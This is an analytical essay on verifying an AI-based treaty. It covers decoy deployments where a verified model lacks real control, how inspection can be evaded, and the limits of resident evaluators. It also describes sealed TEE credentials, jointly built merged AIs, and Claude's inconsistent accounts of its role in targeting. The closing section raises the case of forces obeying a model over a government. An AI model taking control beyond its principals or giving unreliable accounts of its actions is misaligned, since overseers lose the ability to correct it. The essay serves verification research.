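In *AI 2040*, legal research has 200 times as much compute as the covert project. Closing that gap would take 7.6 halvings of the compute needed, or about five years with a halving time of eight months and 2.3 years with Epoch AI's best guess. Legal research will also have advanced by then, and if its stock of chips has grown, its lead in compute will be larger than before.

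In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed data on 809 models. They found that compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, so whoever had the most chips tended to lead. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest benchmark score fell 50-fold in about two years.

Absolute ability matters when a model can do serious harm however good other models are. If a hidden model can help its owner make a dangerous pathogen, South gains little from a better model unless it can produce a treatment in time. Relative ability matters when the two sides' systems compete. A hidden model that looks for flaws in the port authority's software is much less useful if South's stronger model has already found them and engineers have fixed them. Relative ability also matters in planning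 a naval campaign.

This protection fails if the treaty caps what both sides may train. In the original example, with a cap of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations at today's efficiency, a hidden project with 1,300 chips would match the best legal models after two years and pass them in the third. South could avoid this by letting the permitted level of ability rise over time, but that would bring both countries closer to the abilities that made them want a cap.

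If the trend continued long enough, counting chips would stop working. Going from 10,600 H100s to one takes 13.4 halvings, which would take nine years at eight months per halving or four years at 3.6 months. Nobody knows whether methods can improve that far. Barnett argues that compute-based limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

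### Can governments stop methods from spreading?

Companies already keep some methods secret. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Secrecy can therefore delay the spread of methods, although a government can use spies or hire people away to get them.

Governments could also restrict the research itself. Barnett suggests keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can do frontier AI research, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But a state may refuse to let inspectors into its classified laboratories, and interviews will be much less useful once AI systems can do the research.

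Limiting researchers' chips might not be enough either. In an earlier study of 36 innovations used in two leading models, Barnett (2025) concluded that even a limit of eight H100s was unlikely, on its own, to slow progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow progress more. The two findings are compatible, because researchers may be able to invent a method on a few chips and still need thousands to get most of its benefit.

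*AI 2040* proposes making all research public, so that each government can see what the other is working on. A hidden project could use published methods too, so companies would improve their models mainly through larger training runs and methods that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks or software designed for particular chips.

Some critics would restrict publication and station each country's officials in the other's laboratories. This could keep dangerous methods from small groups, but it would not protect South from North, because both governments would learn the methods and either could use them in secret.

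## Could the inspected model be a facade for decisions made elsewhere?

Suppose South has confirmed that North's patrol servers run the inspected weights and has found no hidden chips. North's ships might still take their orders from another source. In a decoy deployment, a verified AI runs but does not make the decisions attributed to it. Those decisions could come from a second model on a few chips that South failed to find, or from an admiral.

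### When does a model have power over a decision?

Cause and effect give the clearest definition. A model has power over a decision if changing its output, and nothing else, would change what happens. Let a(m) be what the ships do when the model gives order m in a particular situation. The model has some power over the decision if

a(m) ≠ a(m′)

for at least two orders, m and m′, that it could give. It has full control if a(m) = m for every such order.

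Suppose the model can order a patrol group to hold position, escort a freighter or withdraw. The captains obey the first two orders, but the admiral has told them to stay put if the model orders a withdrawal. The model can therefore choose between holding and escorting, but it can't bring the ships home. If it never ordered a withdrawal, South could watch for a year and see the captains obey every order. A log of past orders can't prove that the model is in control, because the definition also covers orders the model didn't give.

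Several parties can have power over the same decision. If the model proposes an order and an officer approves it, either could have changed the result. An agreement therefore has to specify which human powers it forbids. For example, it might let officers call ships back but not send them forward.

North could build a decoy in at least four ways:

- **An ignored adviser.** The model writes orders, and officers file them and send their own.
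- **A model overruled on crucial matters.** The ships obey it every day, except when the admiral telephones.
- **A model fed selected information.** The ships always obey, but someone at headquarters chooses which reports the model receives. If it never learns that a group of South's ships is on a rescue mission, it may treat them as a threat.
- **A repeater.** A planning office, perhaps using a second model, attaches a recommendation to each report, and the patrol model nearly always accepts it.

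A repeater, or a model fed selected information, has power under the definition, because the ships would act differently if its order changed. But the people who write the recommendations or select the reports have power too, and South doesn't know about them. The inspection still limits what they can do. If the patrol model refuses to block ports, the planning office would have to disguise a blockade as something like a rescue exercise off the harbour mouth.

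### Comparing the model's orders with what the ships do

An obvious check is to run the verified model on the recorded inputs and compare its answers with the ships' movements, many of which South can see for itself.

Suppose the model makes 1,000 decisions in a year, of which 990 are routine and ten determine whether warships approach South's ports. The captains follow the model on every routine decision, but the admiral overrules it on the other ten. The ships' conduct then matches the model's answers 99% of the time. The match rate would be the same if North were honest and its ships had missed ten orders because of storms and engine trouble.

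Even a model that everyone ignores could match the officers' decisions most of the time. If the model and the officers each choose to hold position 95% of the time and to escort a ship the other 5%, they will agree by chance in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases.

South would learn more by sorting the decisions by importance before comparing them. If 20 of the 1,000 orders concerned the waters near its ports and the admiral overruled ten of them, agreement would be 50% on those orders and 100% on the rest. South could also demand an explanation for each mismatch and check it against engine logs or weather records.

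But sorting helps only once the admiral has intervened. In a quiet year, all 1,000 decisions would match. By the earlier sampling arithmetic, this would rule out an override rate above about 0.3% for similar decisions. It would not limit the rate in a crisis, when the decisions would be different.

A model that only repeats the planning office's recommendation passes the checks perfectly, even in a bad year. The recommendation is part of the recorded input, so the verified model gives the same order when South reruns it, and the ships did carry out that order.

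| Kind of decoy | Would a different order change what the ships do? | Agreement in the example | Evidence more likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored adviser | No | About 90% | Randomised orders |
| Overruled on crucial matters | Only on routine matters | 99%, or 100% in a quiet year | People who know about the override |
| Fed selected information | Yes | 100% | South's own observations |
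| Repeater | Yes | 100% | Replay without the recommendation |

### Credentials, fuel and command records

South can also examine what North's officers can do without the model. It would ask who can issue an order that a ship's equipment accepts, who can release weapons, who pays for fuel and who can disconnect the model. If officers hold a second set of command credentials, the model controls the ships only as long as the officers don't use those credentials. Sealing the credentials so only the model can use them is a separate engineering problem.

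Budgets are useful because ships can't move without fuel. Suppose the model's orders over three months required 40,000 nautical miles of sailing, and North bought enough fuel for 52,000. Bad weather might explain the difference, but so might patrols the model never ordered. This method has the same weakness as compute accounting, because a short trip to a nearby port would fall within the margin of error.

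Command records can reveal an override through timing. If a ship turned at 14:02 and the model's order left the server at 14:05, something else turned the ship. North could not rewrite the records later if it had sent South a hash of each message at the time, but it could leave a telephone call out of the records.

### Changing an order to see what happens

The causal definition suggests an experiment. For routine decisions, the model could produce two orders it rates equally good, such as patrolling the eastern or the western sector. A random number would pick one, and South would watch where the ships went. The two sides would generate the number jointly, as they do for the active warden.

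Ships that ignored the model would go to the right sector about half the time, so they would have a one in 1,024 chance of passing ten such tests. The tests would hardly disadvantage North, since both orders are equally good, and they could run all year without warning.

This would work well against an ignored adviser. But captains with sealed instructions could follow every random order and still disobey in a crisis. To test for that, South would have to stage an emergency that the captains believed was real, which would be reckless between two armed rivals.

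Other experiments can detect control through the model's inputs. In the sealed replay facility, the computers could delete the planning office's recommendation from a recorded input and run the model again. If the order it gives often changes, the recommendation has been steering the model. Some influence is legitimate, because a good model should take competent staff's advice into account. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how much to allow.

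South could look for missing information using events it knows about independently. For example, it knows where its own freighters were at noon and could check whether their radio reports reached the model. If North suppressed one report in twenty, 60 such checks would have a 95% chance of finding a gap. The checks would not reveal whether North had withheld reports from its own submarines.

### Inspectors who stay

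Resident inspectors could watch the people around the model as well as the machines. AI companies have started trying something similar for safety. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories, and it alone decides what falls into those categories.

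The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of the models, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. A company has good reasons to protect all three. But if North withheld the equivalent of customer data, South's inspectors could not see who was using the model's outputs or for what.

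Inside access can still change an evaluator's mind. On 20 October, METR published a review, written under older and more restrictive terms, of an Anthropic risk report. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version of the report contained past examples of worrying behaviour and the monitors' responses to them. After reading it, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested.

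Outsiders may have to take such conclusions on trust. A separate METR project studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

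A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company would not supply the missing material. In a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), it accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Before the October announcement, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

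South's inspectors would be more independent of North, but North would be far less open with them. Staffing would also be a problem, because keeping one inspector in a single room around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week each. A team of six could just about watch the patrol system's control room, but an admiral could make the decisions from any other room in the building. North could also expel the inspectors in a crisis, when an override is most likely, though the expulsion would at least warn South.

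### How insiders exposed Biopreparat

People who know about a secret arrangement can reveal things that no measurement would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes whistleblower programmes as likely to be a key part of checking compliance. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme mentioned earlier is a useful precedent because part of it operated behind a civilian front.

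The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation with its own research institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

Western officials were at first cautious about Pasechnik's information because they knew little about him, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001). In 1991, an American and British team toured four of the sites, where they found cleaned-up laboratories and heard official denials, as CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* recounts. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's chief scientist, confirmed Pasechnik's information after reaching the United States in 1992.

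So a visit by experts who already suspected the truth revealed less than two insiders did. Even the insiders' knowledge was limited, since Biopreparat's own managers lacked clearance to know about the most important decisions. Zilinskas, a specialist at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, noted that the defectors' accounts covered only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme. The Ministry of Defence ran a larger and more important part, which remained unknown to outsiders, at least in the open literature.

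The engineers who maintain North's patrol model might likewise not know about the admiral's sealed instructions, and so sincerely tell South's inspectors that the model commands the ships. South would do better to interview captains, signals officers and the admiral's staff.

Even then, it might wait a long time for someone to talk. If only 12 people know about the instructions, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing them in a given year, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one will is about 6% a year. A second model in a planning office would probably take more people to run, so that kind of decoy would be easier to expose.

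### What role did Claude play in the Iran war?

Military use of AI in 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a model's role, even after the event. The American military has used Anthropic's Claude in its war with Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, report that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest", support decisions and speed up operations. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

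On that first day, 28 February, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. When Bloomberg asked in June whether Claude had played a part, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he believed the military had followed this principle in Minab.

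The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) finds the two statements hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know that it followed the principle. Even if the principle was followed, the model could have had a great deal of power over a human's final decision, if the human approved nearly everything on the list and a different list would have led to different strikes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned Bloomberg that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up.

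We can't tell from the pace alone whether that happened. A single reviewer handling a thousand targets in a day would have had only 86 seconds for each, but 100 teams working in parallel would have had 2.4 hours. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

The official investigation has not publicly settled the matter. In September, press reports described an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the findings it reports, which list reliance on Palantir's system alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) traces these findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor,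 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions by 26 November.

None of these accounts establishes what, if anything, Claude contributed to the strike. Asking the model does not help either. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* found that Claude's answers were inconsistent about which targets it had supposedly helped to select.

Maven is not a decoy, and nobody set it up to satisfy a treaty. Critics fear that its model has more influence than its users admit, whereas South fears that North's model has less. Still, the company that made Maven's model could not say what the model had done, and nine months after the strike the public had no official answer. South would be asking a similar question about a rival that might be trying to mislead it. It should therefore insist that North record the model's inputs, its outputs and every human change to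 its orders from the first day, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Binding the ships instead of the government

One reply is that South only needs to know that no one can use certain powers without the inspected model, even if it doesn't know who governs North. The agreement could require a valid order from the model before patrol ships enter the waters near South's ports or fire their missiles. The admiral could then hold secret meetings and consult other AIs, but couldn't send the ships without that order.

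This is much easier to verify, because South would have to examine a list of ships and weapons instead of a whole chain of command, and could check physical facts about them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that traditional arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent. A lock on a missile launcher is closer to what inspectors know how to check.

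The agreement might not have to bind every ship. If a blockade takes at least 12 ships and North has 40, binding 30 of them leaves 10, which is too few.

The main objection is that North could close the same port by other means, such as mines, aircraft, a cyberattack or armed fishing boats, none of which the patrol model would control. Each one South adds to the list brings the agreement closer to covering North's whole armed forces, which North would be very unlikely to accept. Binding particular powers also does little to stop North from controlling the model through its inputs, because a locked launcher will fire on a valid order from a model that North has fed false information.

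The reply therefore works best where a harm depends on a few large, visible and slow pieces of equipment. A naval blockade comes fairly close, but a cyberattack on the port authority doesn't, since North could launch it from almost any computer. Binding a few weapons also wouldn't be enough if South had signed because it trusted the inspected model's judgement about war and peace in general. South would then need to know that North's leaders follow that judgement, and they could stop doing so without doing anything to the ships.

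## Could control be handed to a model that both sides build or seal?

So far, South has tried to find out where North makes its decisions and whether the inspected model is there. The two states could instead take a model that both have checked and give it the power to decide.

The idea comes from a 2008 discussion on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Its members wanted to know how two very capable AIs, rather than two states, could keep an agreement without a court if they distrusted each other. Wei Dai, a programmer whose "b-money" scheme the Bitcoin white paper cites, started a thread called "prove your source code" on 14 July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

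Tim Freeman suggested that an AI could prove what code it runs by accepting a replacement. If the two AIs are A and B, the procedure has three steps:

1. A and B agree on the code for A's successor.
2. Both monitor the construction of the successor and confirm that it runs this code.
3. A shuts down and gives the successor everything it controls.

B doesn't have to trust A's claims about how A works, because B watched the system that replaced A being built. Dai (2008) remarked in *trade or merge?* that checking a new AI while it is being built seems much easier than proving what an existing one is running.

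In Dai's version, B also shuts down and hands over its resources, so that a single machine running code both have approved takes over from them. Dai called this technique "secure joint construction" in 2009.

In the strait, engineers from both states could assemble a server together, load the inspected patrol model and compare its hash with the recorded one. Both navies would then set their ships to accept orders only from that server. For those ships, South would no longer have to search North's headquarters for the real decision-maker. They would still need parts both sides could trust, which is difficult for AI chips, but they would only have to check one jointly built machine.

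### If only one side hands over its ships

If North hands over its fleet first, South could then keep its own. Dai's answer was to program the joint machine with a fallback rule. If only one side transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that side would have acted. It carries out the agreement only if both transfer.

Suppose two states have agreed to withdraw their warships from the strait, but each can still choose to keep its own there. If both withdraw, each gets a benefit of 3. If both stay, each gets 2. If only one withdraws, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. The table gives North's benefit first.

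| Who transfers | Machine always follows the agreement | Machine uses the fallback rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only North | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Only South | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Neither | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Without the rule, each state does better by keeping its ships, whatever the other does. With the rule, North gets 3 or 2 if it transfers and 2 if it doesn't, so transferring never leaves it worse off.

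This depends on the machine serving North as well as North's own commanders do. To act exactly as North would, it would also need North's war plans, and South's engineers would be examining its code. A cruder fallback would suit governments better. Unless the machine controls both fleets by noon on Friday, it returns the credentials to whoever supplied them. At worst, North would then lose command of its fleet for a few days. This rule works for ships, which North can take back, but not for anything the agreement requires North to destroy.

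The states could also transfer control gradually. If each has 40 ships and they take turns handing over two at a time, the numbers they still control never differ by more than two. Some things can't be divided like this, such as a single command network or an alliance with a third country.

### Merging compared with reading each other's code

Dai conjectured that merging was exactly as powerful as letting each AI read the other's source code before it acts. Readers of the proposal then worked out a formal version for two players.

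In the merging game, each player submits a plan for both players and a fallback action for itself. The machine carries out the plans if they are identical and the fallback actions if they are not. In the code-reading game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. For example, a program could withdraw if the other program is identical to it and stay if not. When both players submit this program, both withdraw, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

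Both games support the same agreements. A player's security level is the best average result it can guarantee whatever the other does. In the strait it is 2, because a state that stays gets at least that much. No player will accept less than its security level, and if a player breaks the agreement, the other's fallback can limit it to that level, so it gains nothing. The enforceable outcomes are therefore exactly those that give each player at least its security level on average.

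That includes both states withdrawing, or a lottery with a three-quarters chance that both withdraw and a one-quarter chance that only South does. The lottery is worth 3.25 to North and 2.25 to South on average. The mathematics shows that a machine could enforce either deal, but it doesn't settle which one the states should choose, so they would still have to bargain.

The result needs several conditions:

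- There are two players, each with a finite number of actions.
- Every submitted program finishes running.
- The merged machine can run lotteries over joint plans. Programs that read each other can do the same by combining random numbers, provided neither player sees the other's number before choosing.
- The submitted code really is the code that runs, and it controls all of the player's actions.

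The last condition assumes away most of South's problem. North can still act after the machine has chosen if it has a second fleet, so the proof no longer applies in that case.

A joint machine does have one practical advantage over two programs that read each other. The two programs have to confirm that each has accepted the other, and a cheat could cut the connection when only one has received that confirmation. Some protocols make this moment very hard to guess. A joint machine avoids the problem because it keeps a single record of who has transferred.

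### Agreeing on what to build

Dai first imagined that the new AI would pursue a weighted average of the two original goals. Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave two examples in which sensible AIs would refuse such a merger.

In one example, an AI wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% made into staples. Each counts success as 1 and failure as 0. They can't both succeed, and a ruinous war, for example, could make both fail. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and an 80% chance if it pursued staples. If it maximises the sum of the two goals, it will always choose paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it won't merge. A coin toss would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance and the staple AI a 40% chance, which both might prefer to a war. But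 a machine that maximises the sum has no reason to toss a coin, so the two AIs would have to build the toss into its design.

In the other example, two AIs with different beliefs find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs a dollar that would be worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Separately, each would try its own, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying either one, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

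Governments disagree about facts at least as often as these AIs do. North may be confident that a channel is mined while South is confident that it is clear, and a machine that compromised between the two beliefs could choose a route that both consider foolish. A narrow agreement mostly avoids this, because the two states can write rules for when a patrol ship may approach a port without merging their values or beliefs. They could also settle a list of disputed cases before the handover, and leave the ships where they are in any case the list doesn't cover.

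### What the machine never receives

The joint machine can count the ships it controls. It can't count the ones that North kept.

Suppose North secretly holds back four submarines. If nobody notices, the machine withdraws the rest of both fleets, and North gets 4 instead of 3. If South notices, the fallback applies and North gets 2. North gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if caught, so by the earlier deterrence formula South needs more than a 50% chance of noticing. If the submarines were enough to win the whole dispute, so that North got 12 instead of 4, South would need more than a 90% chance. The fallback rule makes the handover safe against a rival who openly refuses to take part, but not against one who takes part while secretly holding back some of its fleet.

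The joint machine would be far stronger than any fleet one side kept back, so a few withheld ships wouldn't matter much. If each side had 40 ships and North withheld four, the machine would command 76 ships against four. This argument is weak for cyberattacks, because North could plan them with a few hidden chips.

A proposal in Lawfare applies similar reasoning to countries. If the United States and China merely promised to share their best models, either could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior version. The proposal calls for a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world. As long as it stayed at the frontier, neither country would fear that the other was secretly ahead. But each government could send its second-best researchers and keep its most useful methods at home, and the other would struggle to tell a deliberately weak contribution from an honest one.

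People are a further difficulty. In Freeman's procedure the old AI shuts down, but North's government, its army and the engineers who built the patrol model would all still be there after the handover, and anyone loyal to the old command could keep acting for it. Dai suggested that minds that can't merge might instead modify themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to check, but also noted that once only two groups are left, no third party remains. Two rival states start in roughly that position, and human beings can't rewrite their own goals on request.

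### An AI with the only password

In a small experiment in 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which works on software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried to give an AI agent sole control of a Twitter account. An account is much simpler to hand over than a fleet. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes their method. The agent, called TEE_HEE, started on 29 October, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*.

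TEE_HEE's developers wanted to show that no human was secretly writing its posts. With other AI accounts, a person typically copies the model's text into Twitter or at least knows the password, so observers have to trust that person. Nobody could check a promise to forget the password, so the developers arranged never to know it.

1. They gave an email account and a Twitter account to software running inside a TEE.
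2. The software checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced its password with one generated inside the TEE.
3. It changed the Twitter password in the same way and made the email account the only contact address. It also removed any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all open sessions.
4. The TEE then produced an attestation report that included the account's name. Anyone could compare the report with the published code.

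After that, the agent posted every 30 minutes. It also had an Ethereum wallet, which was far easier to hand over because whoever holds the private key controls the money. The software only had to generate the key inside the TEE and never release it.

TEE_HEE's memory and the program that ran the agent were inside the TEE, but its language model was outside. The program sent its requests to a model through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Nous Research acknowledges trusting OpenRouter to run the right one. Someone there could have swapped the model or typed the replies without changing the attestation report. *The MEV Letter*, a Flashbots newsletter, therefore went too far in describing TEE_HEE as "a fully autonomous AI agent". The experiment gave good evidence about who held the password but little about who composed the posts.

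The developers also kept some power. They could unplug the machine during the first seven days, after which the software would give them the passwords so they could recover the account. Twitter could also have suspended the account at any time.

Putting everything inside the TEE would close the largest gap. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* sketches such a design, in which the TEE holds the private key and runs all the agent's code. The design protects the key only while the TEE remains secure, which is a weak assumption if North owns the building.

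### Actions that need several keys

North and South could seal the patrol model's credentials in the same way. The TEE would generate the key that ships recognise, and would use it only while running the approved weights and code. If North loaded a fine-tuned copy, that copy would have no key.

Small pilots of joint approval already exist. *Auditor in a box* describes an open model that runs inside a TEE and examines private data for an audit, using only commands both parties have agreed on. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the protected environment would run only after both sides had approved the job. Both sides also agreed in advance who would receive the result.

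The trial fell short of its design in ways that would matter in a treaty. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts was too much work, so some proprietary code remained, and the evaluators could not inspect or approve all of it. Builds of Google's operating system for the environment also use private signing keys, which an outsider trying to reproduce a build would not have. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement, but South could not as readily accept code that might contain a way to extract the key.

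A sealed key also creates a risk for its owner. If the server burned down, North's ships would have no valid source of orders. TEE_HEE's timed release solved this for a Twitter account, but in a treaty it would give North the key after a week. North and South could instead split a recovery key three ways with a neutral state, so that any two of the three could reconstruct it.

Suppose the key is 58. Whoever sets up the system draws the line y = 58 + 3x and gives North the point (1, 61), South (2, 64) and the neutral state (3, 67). Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can have any height at x = 0. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one point doesn't even narrow the range of possible keys.) Whoever draws the line knows the key, so the TEE would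 have to create the points itself and never reveal the line.

With this arrangement, North could not start a recovery alone, but it could start one together with the neutral state, and South alone could not stop them. South would therefore have to choose that state with care.

The most dangerous actions could require more than one signature. A missile launcher might fire only on an order signed with the model's sealed key and by both governments. North would probably accept this for a few weapons aimed at the strait, but not for its whole navy, because that would give South a veto in any war with a third country. Orders to turn back could require only North's signature, so that North wouldn't have to wait for South's approval to prevent an accident.

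### Why a state has no password

A password gives exclusive control of a Twitter account because Twitter's computers block anyone who doesn't have it. The account exists only on those computers, so there is no other way to access it.

North could still control a ship in many ways without the model's credentials. Its engineers could replace the part that checks signatures, or the captain could steer by hand. Even if the locks on the launchers held, the government could buy new launchers, and if the model had the keys to the navy's bank accounts, the finance ministry could open new accounts. Only the patrol model would then have the credentials, but they would no longer control anything, and every attestation report would still be valid. South might notice the new equipment, but it would again have to look for undeclared resources.

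The model would also depend on people to supply its electricity and to fuel and repair the ships, and those people could stop cooperating. North could switch off the server as easily as TEE_HEE's developers could have unplugged theirs. The locks might still keep the ships away from South's ports then, if they required a fresh order for each approach.

Nous Research writes that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". TEE_HEE could defend its password against its own developers, at least for a week. To control North in the same sense, the patrol model would need to be able to defend the ships, bases and power supply against North's army. That would take soldiers or machines that obeyed the model over North's government, and South would have to trust them too. If the inspection had missed a flaw in the model, both states might be unable to take back control.
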